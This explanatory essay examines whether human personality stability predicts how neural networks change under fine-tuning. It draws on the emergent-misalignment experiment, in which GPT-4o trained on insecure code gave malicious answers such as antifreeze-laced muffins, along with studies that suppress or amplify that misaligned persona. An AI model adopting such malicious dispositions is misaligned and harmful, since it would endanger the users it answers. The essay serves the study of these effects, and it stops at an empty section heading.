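# Human behaviour as an analogy for how neural networks generalise when their training changes

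## What is the argument about humans and retrained networks?

Artificial neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots, are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. When developers train a network further on new examples, they have to guess how its behaviour will change. One common way is to think about how a person would respond to the same lessons, but researchers disagree about whether this is a good analogy.

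Suppose a company pays a decent programmer to spend a month writing code with security flaws that a hacker could exploit. She would get better at writing such code but otherwise remain much the same person, and her friends would be astonished if she began advising people to poison their spouses. A language model changed much more after similar training. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues took GPT-4o, the model that then ran most versions of ChatGPT, and trained it further on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. For example, it answered a question about a tiresome husband by suggesting muffins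 laced with antifreeze. Malicious answers made up 20% of its replies to a selection of questions and 5.9% of its replies to a larger set, while GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave one.

The programmer is imaginary, so the claim about her rests on common sense, while the claim about the model rests on an experiment. That difference is one reason to examine both claims more closely.

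### How training sets a network's behaviour

A neural network consists of many simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number that researchers call a weight, and the weights together fix how the network turns an input (a question, say) into an output (the next word of an answer). Gradient descent is the method that sets them. It runs the network on some examples and measures the error, L, meaning how far the outputs fall from the wanted ones. Then it works out, for every weight w, whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce that error, and moves all the weights a small step accordingly:

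w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The term ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error as w changes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats with the next examples, many thousands of times. L measures only the error on the current examples, so the plain rule has no term for behaviour that the network learned earlier. Because the same weights serve many tasks, a step that improves the fit to some code can also shift the answers to questions about marriage.

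Developers of language models apply this method in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict text from across the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has a broad range of information but is not yet an assistant. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant, and it includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains a network further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises the others.

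Anyone with access can also fine-tune a finished assistant, as the Truthful AI group did. This can take little new data. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that pretraining and fine-tuning data differ in scale by many orders of magnitude.

The argument is about dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Honesty under pressure is an example, and one honest answer is not enough to establish it. A language model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so its disposition is usually a matter of how often it behaves a certain way. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, described the insecure-code models this way, saying that they sometimes gave a nice response and sometimes a malicious one.

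Whether dispositions survive new training matters in practice because developers often keep fine-tuning their models after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. A LessWrong post, *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, discusses future large language models (LLMs) that learn on the job. At present, a company aligns one fixed version of a model, training it to act on the values the company intends, and relies on that version not drifting far during use. A model that kept learning could adjust its goals to fit new information, and the company's earlier tests would then no longer describe it accurately.

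### The argument in steps

1. People keep their dispositions when someone teaches them new things (the retention premise).
2. A neural network's dispositions change easily and widely with its training data (the sensitivity premise).
3. Human behaviour is a useful guide to a retrained network only if people and networks respond alike to the same change in what they learn (the bridging assumption).
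4. Therefore human behaviour is a poor guide to what a network will do when its training changes.

The argument is valid. If people keep their dispositions and networks do not, the two respond differently to the same change, and the bridging assumption then rules out the analogy. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the three premises.

The argument given here is a reconstruction, because it has no canonical source. Writers who come close to it mostly state only part of it, often for another purpose. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, lists four differences between how a person learns and how gradient descent trains a network. Networks have separate phases for training and use, which people seemingly don't. Networks need several orders of magnitude more text than a person of comparable fluency ever sees. A person can pick up a skill from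 an explanation or a handful of examples, while fine-tuning takes a large dataset. Finally, training a network on one skill can ruin its performance on another, whereas human skills fade but never suddenly vanish. Only this last difference bears directly on retention, and it concerns skills, which are not quite the same as character. Buckman also argues that the field picked the wrong human analogy, and compares gradient descent to human evolution instead.

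The contrast between how people and networks forget is much older than language models. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) contrasted the gradual forgetting of people with the sudden and complete loss that can occur when a network learns something new. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) still describe learning from a changing stream of data as natural for the brain and very challenging for networks. French reasoned that a plausible model of human cognition ought to forget gradually, so a network that forgets all at once is a bad model and needs repair. He was using human behaviour as a standard for networks to meet, whereas the argument about retraining is about whether human behaviour can predict what networks will do.

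*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, probably comes closest to the full conclusion. It argues that an AI would not respond to kindergarten or Soviet re-education as a human does, because human reactions to schooling are a product of human brains. It cites the Soviet attempt to create a selfless New Soviet Man as evidence that human nature reasserts itself. But this evidence supports something narrower than the retention premise, because it concerns drives that people share as a species, and a programmer's honesty may be an acquired habit. The page also doesn't rely on the sensitivity premise, since it says that nobody can freely program an AI to show whatever behaviour they like either. Its case rests on the differences in architecture and origin between humans and AIs, so a network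 whose behaviour held up under retraining would not refute it.

Another LessWrong post, *DL training == human learning is a bad analogy*, gives a reason to expect sensitivity (DL is deep learning, the training of networks with many layers). It argues that evolution built most of the human mind and a lifetime of learning adds comparatively little, whereas training builds most of what is in a network. If that is right, it would be unsurprising if more training undid what earlier training built, while a person's schooling left the inherited part alone. The sensitivity premise also requires that a *small* amount of training be enough, which doesn't follow from this argument.

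Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on their training examples but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. This makes surprises likely after a change of training. But the argument is about how little the training data determine a network's behaviour, and a network that is unpredictable in this sense could still be hard to change once trained.

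Some researchers reject the conclusion. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about the psychology of AI in human terms. If they are right, a good judge of character might predict a broad change in behaviour after fine-tuning.

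### What counts as the same change

The bridging assumption causes more trouble than either premise, because it concerns people and networks responding to the same change, and the changes in the opening contrast are different. The programmer knows that her code is insecure and why the company wants it. The model's examples showed a user asking for help and an answer containing a security flaw, with no sign that the code was flawed. A closer human counterpart would be a programmer who secretly puts such flaws into work for customers who asked for sound code. Most people would expect that programmer to be untrustworthy elsewhere too. The match is still imperfect, because the sabotage would mostly reveal a character the programmer already had, whereas the model received its examples from outside. But the gap between person and machine is much smaller once the lessons are more alike.

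In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner argues that critics of deep networks show comparative bias, meaning that they judge machines and people by different standards. These critics say that the networks need too much data and are brittle, and conclude that they are unlike human minds.

The words "respond alike" are also too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument from analogy as one that starts from known similarities between a source and a target, and concludes that the target shares a further feature of the source *or has a similar one*. For example, engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes. Water looks little like a twisted beam, but the same equations govern both. Similarly, if networks forgot ten times as fast as people but in the same circumstances,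 people would still be a good guide to the circumstances in which networks forget.

Not every difference counts against an analogy. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that an analogy fails when the difference involves the essential properties or causes at work in the source. This matters for Buckman's point about how much text networks need, because a network might need a thousand times more text than a child to learn a language and still retain it just as well. A difference counts against the analogy here only if it bears on why people keep their dispositions, or on why new habits do or don't carry over to other situations.

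### Retention and spread

Whether a system keeps its old behaviour and whether its new behaviour spreads are separate questions, and the argument conflates them. To test retention, a researcher compares what the system does in the same situations before and after the new training. To test spread, the researcher looks for the newly trained behaviour in situations that the training never covered. A network could lose an old ability without the new behaviour spreading, for example if it forgot arithmetic while learning French but never answered a sum in French.

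An experiment can also show that a new tendency spread without showing that an older one was lost. In an earlier Truthful AI experiment, which Quanta Magazine also describes, the researchers fine-tuned models on choices such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. A model trained this way described its own decisions as "bold", although words like "risk" never appeared in the data.

The insecure-code model shows new behaviour spreading and old behaviour being lost at the same time. It gave malicious replies to harmless questions far from its training examples, and each one replaced a decent reply that GPT-4o would earlier have given. At least one old disposition seems to have survived, because the model refused when the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe. Where a system already had a settled way of behaving, new behaviour spreads by replacing the old, but elsewhere one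 can happen without the other.

The retention premise is about what people keep. The sensitivity premise is that networks change *easily*, which concerns retention, and *widely*, which concerns spread. No premise covers how far new behaviour spreads in people, so the premises allow a comparison only on retention. If a person who learns to cut corners at work starts cutting them at home, networks and people might be similar on spread even if they differ completely on forgetting. Conversely, a network that keeps its old skills as well as any adult might apply a new habit in situations where no adult would.

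The effects of retraining can also weaken as they spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on liberal and conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions of worldview and a task that measures gender bias. The ideological shift was smaller on questions less similar in meaning to the training material, but it still influenced the models' behaviour on downstream tasks. A useful human analogy would have to predict roughly how much the effect weakens, as well as whether habits spread at all.

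### Three uses of an analogy

How closely humans and networks must match depends on what the analogy is used for. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* distinguishes between using an analogy to suggest a new property, to support a belief in one, and to illustrate an idea in teaching. For retrained networks, the uses that matter are predicting behaviour, finding hypotheses, and explaining results.

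Using human behaviour to predict what a network will do requires a track record, not a shared mechanism. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electrical fluid of the laboratory, including the colour of its light and its crooked path. He inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid, and he asked for an experiment to test this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the case to show that an analogy can persuade without any known causal link. To test the human analogy, researchers would write down what a person would do after some course of training, train the network, and count the hits and misses over many cases. The antifreeze muffin is a single miss, and perhaps not even that if the human comparison was the wrong one.

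An analogy needs much less support if it only supplies hypotheses. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done until then. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and finally on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The curled tails only had to make the guess worth testing. The numbered argument hardly weakens this use of the analogy, because a researcher can take ideas from human psychology, find that half of them fail in networks, and still benefit overall.

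Explaining why a network changed is the most demanding use of the analogy, because it requires the same kind of cause in networks and people. Nineteenth-century physicists who studied the lines in atomic spectra treated atoms as something like tuning forks and looked for the patterns a vibrating fork would produce. The analogy guided their research for years, but quantum theory then explained the lines in an entirely different way. It is easy to make the same mistake with language models, since they learn from human writing and can reproduce human patterns without the human causes. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of an AI that imitates a drunk person. Someone who knows how drunk people talk could predict the AI's sentences rather well, even though alcohol would not be the cause of them.

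## Which part of human learning, if any, does training a network resemble?

The retention premise applies to fine-tuned networks only if fine-tuning corresponds to teaching, and researchers disagree about that. Some compare training to a person's learning over a lifetime, others to evolution or animal breeding. Fine-tuning also has something in common with brain surgery, which can change a person's character in ways that few lessons can. These comparisons lead to quite different expectations about what happens when the training data change.

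### Training as learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that training has little in common with evolution, because evolution works on two levels. It changes the genes that build a brain, and the brain then does its own learning, most of which is lost when the person dies. Pope estimates that even at a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one small step. Large networks are instead trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights directly, much as experience changes the connections in a brain, and each step builds on the last. Human lives also offer far more cases to learn from than human evolution does, since billions of people have grown up but humans evolved only once.

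Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, compares human learning with AI training in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He matches the genome with the code that engineers write to train and run an AI, so the engineers take the place of evolution. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained AI.

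On this view, fine-tuning a finished assistant is like giving an adult a new course of lessons, so the retention premise applies directly and the assistant should keep most of its character. But the lifetime comparison can suggest wide change as well as narrow change if one pictures the learner as a child instead of a settled adult. A reader commenting on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a LessWrong post, compared a fine-tuned model to a ten-year-old who has often watched a parent punch a doctor. The child would probably learn to hit people in general, rather than learning to hit doctors but stay polite to police officers.

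Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has long objected that children don't simply absorb their upbringing. According to a comment on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that humans could end up with many different values and have some strategy for learning from their parents and surroundings which ones to adopt. A network without that strategy might be treated just as kindly and learn something very different.

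Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out rather like an untrained network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets goals and rewards. Developers supply a counterpart to the steering subsystem when they decide what to reward, which answers the objection in principle. But one difference matters for retention. A person's steering subsystem stays active through every lesson, while a network in fine-tuning gets only the new signal unless its developers add others. If the programmer from the opening example winces whenever she harms a customer, that reaction may go on training her throughout her month of writing bad code.

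The lifetime view also suggests giving networks different upbringings to see whether a good one protects them later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar experiment. Its four models were pretrained on different mixtures of text about AI, and the one given extra text about well-behaved AI started with a lower rate of bad behaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on each of three narrow sets of bad examples, covering medical advice, risky finance and extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and the one with the good upbringing gave answers about as extreme as the others did. Its upbringing therefore did not give it the protection against later bad influences that a good upbringing may give people. The comparison is loose, though, since reading about good conduct is only a small part of an upbringing.

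### Training as evolution

Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution, and a human lifetime to in-context learning, which is what a model picks up from the text in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Pretraining packs a huge amount of text into weights, much as evolution slowly packed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA. Learning within a lifetime or a conversation is fast and takes few resources by comparison, and a few examples in a prompt can give a model a new skill at once. Buckman also argues that evolution and gradient descent are mathematically similar, because under certain assumptions the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the slope of fitness, just as a step of gradient descent follows the slope of the error.

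The LessWrong post *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* draws nearly the same analogy, with weights playing the role of DNA. According to the post, ChatGPT knows that Lincoln was a US president only in the way a child knows to pull a hand away from a hot oven. What a person knows about Lincoln would correspond to something the user mentioned earlier in the conversation.

If this is right, the retention premise is about the wrong process. A person in a classroom would be better compared to a model reading new material in its prompt, which may change the model's behaviour until the conversation ends but doesn't change its weights. Fine-tuning would be further evolution, and lineages do lose abilities that are no longer useful in their environment. One reader of Buckman's essay thought it a shame that we "catastrophically forgot" how to breathe underwater after our ancestors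 left the sea. But that loss took many generations, and Buckman describes evolution as slow to take in new information. The comparison therefore gives a reason to expect forgetting, but not after only 6,000 examples.

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the sizes don't match. The human genome has only billions of base pairs, while a brain has trillions of synapses, each of which stores roughly as much information as one weight. The commenter guessed that people learn about 99.9% of what their synapses hold during their lives. A language model's weights hold vastly more than its prompt, so the weights would resemble everything a person has learned, and the prompt would resemble short-term memory. The post's author replied that size can mislead, because a short program can expand into very long machine code and many synapses may be redundant, but later withdrew most of the post.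 Buckman concedes that language models already have too many weights to fit the comparison with DNA, and that a model begins a conversation far more capable than a newborn.

In an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, placed pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and human learning. A network starts from random weights, whereas a brain starts with regions already connected to its inputs and outputs, so training has to supply some of what people get from evolution. He placed learning from the prompt between long-term and short-term human learning. Treating training as intermediate probably fits the facts better than equating it with either evolution or human learning, but it is hard to derive a prediction from this view, because a process halfway between the two might forget like either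 one.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares instead use evolution as a warning that training a system for one goal can produce a system with other goals. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet people use contraception. They also think the two processes differ in some respects. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that natural selection had to fit everything into about 750 megabytes of DNA. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, since it can store what it learns in billions or trillions of weights.

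They think this shortage of space helps explain why some people genuinely care about honesty. Genes could not hold a complete guide to lying, so real honesty was a simpler solution. Gradient descent, however, can store an enormous number of separate conversational patterns in a network. If a network's honesty consists of many such patterns, one might expect retraining to damage it in only some situations. The insecure-code model fits this only partly, because it kept at least one refusal but turned malicious on many unrelated subjects at once.

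### Training as selective breeding

Some writers prefer to compare training to selective breeding rather than to evolution, which nobody directs. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in, much as developers choose the training text and the rewards. Dogs are an encouraging example, because they have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and the breeds that attack people are mostly those bred for aggression.

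Breeding can also produce unwanted traits, which is relevant to how far new behaviour spreads. Selecting the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop has produced aggressive hens that make their neighbours less productive. Selecting insects for small populations has produced insects that eat larvae rather than insects that breed less. In both cases, the unwanted trait was the easiest route to the result the breeder selected for. These cases resemble the insecure-code experiment more closely than anything in the lifetime or evolution comparisons does, because there too a narrow selection brought an unwanted trait.

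The comparison with dog breeding is much less help with retention. Breeders change the character of a breed by replacing each generation with different dogs, so no single dog keeps or loses a habit. They also have to wait for useful variation to turn up, while gradient descent can adjust every weight after every batch of examples. People who like the breeding comparison accept these differences and agree that such fine adjustments are closer to learning in a brain. They still want to keep the comparison because developers, like breeders, can choose what to reward, whereas parents can't switch off the pleasure a child gets from humiliating someone.

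### Fine-tuning as a direct change to the brain

People can also lose much of their character without being taught anything. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* describes EVR, the comptroller of a home-building firm, whose personality changed after surgeons removed a tumour near the front of his brain. His cognitive performance remained normal, but he lost his social tact so completely that he went bankrupt and his wife and friends abandoned him. He had learned acceptable behaviour and practised it for most of his life, so he lost dispositions he had already formed. Eslinger and Damasio, who reported the case, called the condition acquired sociopathy.

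The location of a brain injury makes a large difference to whether a personality disorder follows. *Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury* covers 1,027 head-injury cases in Shanghai. Psychiatrists found personality disorders in 52.7% of the people with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes, but in only 11.0% of the others. Forensic cases are probably not typical of head injuries, so the gap between the groups is more informative than either rate.

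Age seems to matter too, as personality changes tend to be more severe after frontal brain injuries in childhood than in adulthood. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a man of 40 who had been impulsive and disinhibited since a frontal injury at age nine. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review, links some frontal injuries before age 16 to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it.

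Fine-tuning resembles surgery in that the developer changes the inside of the network directly, and the change doesn't require the network to understand or accept a lesson. Some researchers already describe safety training as an operation and the loss of other abilities as a lobotomy. If the likeness is close, a network could keep its abilities and lose its character, as EVR did. The retention premise would not help to predict this, because it is about what people keep when they *learn*. We would also expect the result to depend on which part of the network changed, and hardly at all on what the training examples meant.

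But the effect of training depends heavily on what the examples mean. When Betley's group fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. OpenAI likewise found that models became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers in a narrow field, but not after training on correct ones. In this respect, training differs from removing part of someone's frontal lobe, which has the same effect whatever the surgeon's reasons.

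The change is also easy to undo. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fully suppressed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples, whereas EVR's change of personality was lasting. The harmful behaviour also seems to rely on something the network already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of internal activity in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This looks more like turning up an existing tendency than breaking something, and fits the idea that post-training selects among characters learned in pretraining.

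Training could be compared to a drug instead of to surgical damage. A drug can change a person's behaviour without teaching them anything, its effect can grow with the dose, and it can wear off. This comparison would account for the reversal but not for the security course, because a drug's effect doesn't depend on what a set of examples means. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that it usually isn't valid to think of AIs as brain-damaged humans, though they allow narrow exceptions. They compare the language models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories, because those models remembered events from before the end of their training but not what a user told them yesterday.

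### Are these comparisons evidence?

Some critics think none of this should count as evidence about AI, though the dispute has mostly been about evolution. People who expect AI to turn out badly often argue that human evolution is the best guide because it is the only known case of a blind search process producing a general intelligence. Critics reply that anyone who wants to know how networks generalise should study networks. The evolution analogy doesn't help researchers predict which version of gradient descent will work better, for example, so it is odd to trust it on a much harder question. Evolution is also not the only case, since a baby's brain develops into a general intelligence too, by a process that may be closer to training.

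Pope argues that an outcome of evolution is no evidence about AI if we know what mechanism caused it and AI training lacks that mechanism. He gives the example of a car maker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says that other car makers have nothing to learn from it. The same reasoning applies to human learning. If people keep their character because of something that fine-tuning lacks, their stability is no reason to expect networks to be stable.

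Applying this test requires knowing which features of training a biological process would need to share. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) tries to identify them. He argues that a wide range of modern AI rests on supervised learning, in which a system makes a guess, compares it with a target and adjusts itself to reduce the error. A biological counterpart would need to make small corrections in response to feedback on individual guesses, and to use the same basic rule for very different tasks, such as vision and language. It would not need to be built like an artificial network.

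Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, denies that supervised learning happens in nature, and points out that squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild accepts that animals don't receive sets of labelled examples. But a brain that predicts what it will see next can check its prediction a moment later, without a teacher. Evidence also suggests that dopamine signals in mammals track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as one common method of reinforcement learning does. Rothschild asks only what would follow if AI were a useful model of human learning.

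All of his features also describe how a system acquires something new. Two learners could share them all and still differ in what they retain, for example if only one kept encountering its old situations.

### Differences that matter for retention

The table compares an ordinary course of lessons with ordinary fine-tuning. The last column gives reasons to expect a difference in retention, not measured effects.

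| Condition | Person taking a course | Network in fine-tuning | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examples? | A teacher chooses the lessons, but the learner chooses much of her other experience | The developer chooses the data or the tasks | A person can seek out situations that suit her old habits |
| Does old experience continue alongside? | Usually, through family, friends and other work | Only if the developer includes it | Old habits get practice |
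| Does the learner know why? | Usually, and she can ask | Only if the training material makes it clear | She can treat the lesson as an exercise |
| How many repetitions? | Sometimes an explanation and a few examples | Often thousands of examples | Each update is another chance to disturb old behaviour |
| Can all weights change? | Learning changes many connections, but inborn drives are mostly hardwired | Yes, unless the developer freezes some | Fixed parts can support old behaviour |

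How many repetitions people need depends partly on how they use explanations. Nam and McClelland, psychologists at Stanford, taught adults an abstract reasoning task using a brief tutorial and explanations of their mistakes. The adults differed drastically from a representative neural network in how they learned and in their ability to generalise beyond the range of the training examples. Current language models can also learn a task from an explanation in the prompt, but this doesn't change their weights. In this respect, a model reading instructions may now be more like a student than a model being fine-tuned is.

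Developers control many of these conditions. They can make fine-tuning more like teaching, or less, by choosing whether to mix in old examples, state the purpose of the training or freeze some of the weights. The insecure-code experiment was not much like teaching, because the model got no ordinary work in between the insecure examples. If the programmer spent her month on nothing except sabotage and saw no friends or family, it isn't obvious that she would be unchanged afterwards.

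## How well do people keep their dispositions when they learn something new?

No researcher has paid programmers to write sabotaged code for a month and then tested their honesty, so the evidence on whether people keep their dispositions is indirect. Psychologists have tracked people's character through new jobs, therapy and military service, and measured how much people remember of an old lesson after learning a new one. In these studies, broad character traits last well. Memories last much less well, and a child can lose a whole language within months.

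### How psychologists measure the stability of character

Most of this research uses questionnaires about five broad personality traits known as the Big Five: agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness. None of these traits is the same as honesty under pressure. The closest is probably agreeableness, which covers how considerate and accommodating a person is.

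Psychologists measure stability in two ways. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, and it is high if those who scored above others the first time still do. Mean-level change is how far the average score moves. Suppose four people take a test of conscientiousness twice, some years apart, with one of two outcomes:

| | First test | Second test, if everyone gains a point | Second test, if neighbours swap places |
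|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with first test | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If four people are scored on a trait and each later gains a point, rank-order stability is perfect even though all four have changed. If instead the top two swap scores and the bottom two do the same, the average stays the same, but again all four have changed. The premise that people keep their dispositions therefore needs support from both measures.

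In *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) compiled 3,217 such correlations from 152 studies. For tests 6.7 years apart, the average correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, then levelled off at around 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. So people of about 30 change places over almost seven years roughly as much as the swapping neighbours in the table. Correlations were lower when the tests were further apart.

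A later meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), used newer data on 178,503 people. It also found that personality becomes more stable through early life, but found little evidence that this continues after age 25. On average, people also become more mature with age, and emotional stability in particular keeps increasing. An adult's character is therefore fairly settled but still changes. A child's is much less settled, so the premise that people keep their dispositions when they learn something new is much weaker for children, which matters when comparing a fine-tuned model to a ten-year-old.

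These correlations probably understate how stable people are, because questionnaires are noisy. One short German questionnaire gave a correlation of only 0.57 for agreeableness over 18 months, and people's real agreeableness probably didn't change that much in that time. However, *Personality Stability and Change* found that measures of narrow traits were less stable than measures of broad ones. Honesty under pressure is narrower than any of the Big Five, so the figures for broad traits may overstate how stable it is.

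### New jobs, marriages and therapy

People in these studies learned many things between the tests, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of learning any one of them. Studies of major life events come closer, because a new job or a baby forces people to learn new behaviour at a known time.

*Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven large surveys of 196,256 people in total in Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Each survey had measured personality at least three times. For ten events, including marriage, childbirth, divorce, unemployment and retirement, the researchers compared people who went through the event with similar people who did not. Starting a new job predicted more conscientiousness and emotional stability, and marriage predicted less openness. But the average effect was only 0.05 standard deviations,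 which would move someone from the 50th to the 52nd percentile.

*Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023), an earlier meta-analysis, covered 44 studies and 121,187 people. It also found reliable but small effects, which were larger for events at work than for events in love. The two analyses share some of their data, so they aren't fully independent.

A small average change doesn't prove that each person stayed the same. If divorce made half of people warmer and half colder, the average change could be zero. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a major upheaval usually changes an adult's character greatly.

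Haehner and colleagues discuss a theory that could explain why the effects are small. Under this theory, an event changes a trait only if it changes a person's everyday behaviour for a long time. A new job might make someone more conscientious because she has to be punctual every morning, and the habit gradually becomes part of her character. If this is right, most events don't change character because they leave most of daily life the same.

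Therapy has much larger effects. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) combined 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatment, and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks, enough to move an average person to roughly the 64th percentile. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion, and the changes lasted after treatment ended. The effect also appeared in true experiments, so it was not due only to patients who would have recovered anyway.

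So adult traits can change within six months, which rules out a strong version of the retention premise, that adult character is fixed. But therapists work directly on the patient's emotional problems, whereas the premise is about people who learn something else. Patients also usually want to change. *Volitional personality trait change* reports two 16-week randomised experiments on people who wanted to increase some trait, and they tended to report that they had. A programme that taught them to make specific plans for when and how to act differently helped, while a second programme had no effect. A learner's own goals can evidently affect whether their traits change, and the programmer in the opening example presumably doesn't want to become malicious.

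Long professional training is a closer match to teaching. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed 244 students from their first year to their sixth. On average, their agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations and their conscientiousness fell by 0.25. The students were also growing up during those years, so these changes can't all be attributed to the course. Their average rank-order stability was 0.56, about what Roberts and DelVecchio found for people of college age in general, so medical school doesn't seem to have changed how the students ranked relative to one another more than those years normally would.

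### Military service

Armies control far more of a learner's life than medical schools do. In *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the psychologist Joshua Jackson described military service as one of the few situations in which someone else completely controls a person's daily actions. He said that someone works from morning to night to break down the recruit's individuality and replace it with something else.

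Jackson and his colleagues studied this in *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012). Germany then had conscription, but young men could refuse army service and do civilian duties instead. Military service lasted nine months, including three months of training, according to Fradera's *Be all you can be* (2012). The researchers matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians whose personalities had been similar beforehand, then retested everyone two years after the first test.

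Both groups became more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic, as young adults usually do. The only difference was that agreeableness rose less among the soldiers (0.21 standard deviations) than among the civilians (0.32). The soldiers still scored lower on agreeableness five years after training, when they had gone on to college or jobs. This is also weak evidence that the effects of training spread beyond the barracks, because the questionnaire asked about the men's conduct in general. The civilians are an imperfect baseline, though, since their own duties may have made them more considerate.

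People also choose training that suits them. Before any training, the men who joined the army scored about 0.29 standard deviations lower on agreeableness than those who refused. That gap is more than twice the difference that service later made. A study without the matching could easily have attributed this existing gap to the army.

Schult and Sparfeldt (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, could not confirm the result in a more representative German sample. Agreeableness stayed about the same in both groups, and conscientiousness rose in both. They concluded that personality was remarkably stable despite the upheaval in the men's daily lives. But they had only 129 men, 55 of them soldiers, which is too few to detect a difference as small as 0.11 standard deviations, so their result fits either no effect or the small one Jackson's team found.

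The more recent *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland* (Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn) found a different pattern when it compared 1,191 Swiss soldiers with 441 civilians over 54 weeks, including the soldiers' 18 weeks of basic training. During training, extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability rose more among the soldiers. Afterwards the two groups changed at similar rates, so the soldiers apparently kept their gains. However, only 288 participants remained by the end. *Study on deployed soldiers indicates that personalities are surprisingly stable* (Dolan, 2020) describes research in which deployment brought most soldiers no lasting improvement in character.

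Months of close control seem to shift a few traits slightly, and the studies disagree about which ones. This supports the retention premise fairly well. No study here found anything like the change in the insecure-code model.

### Interference in memory

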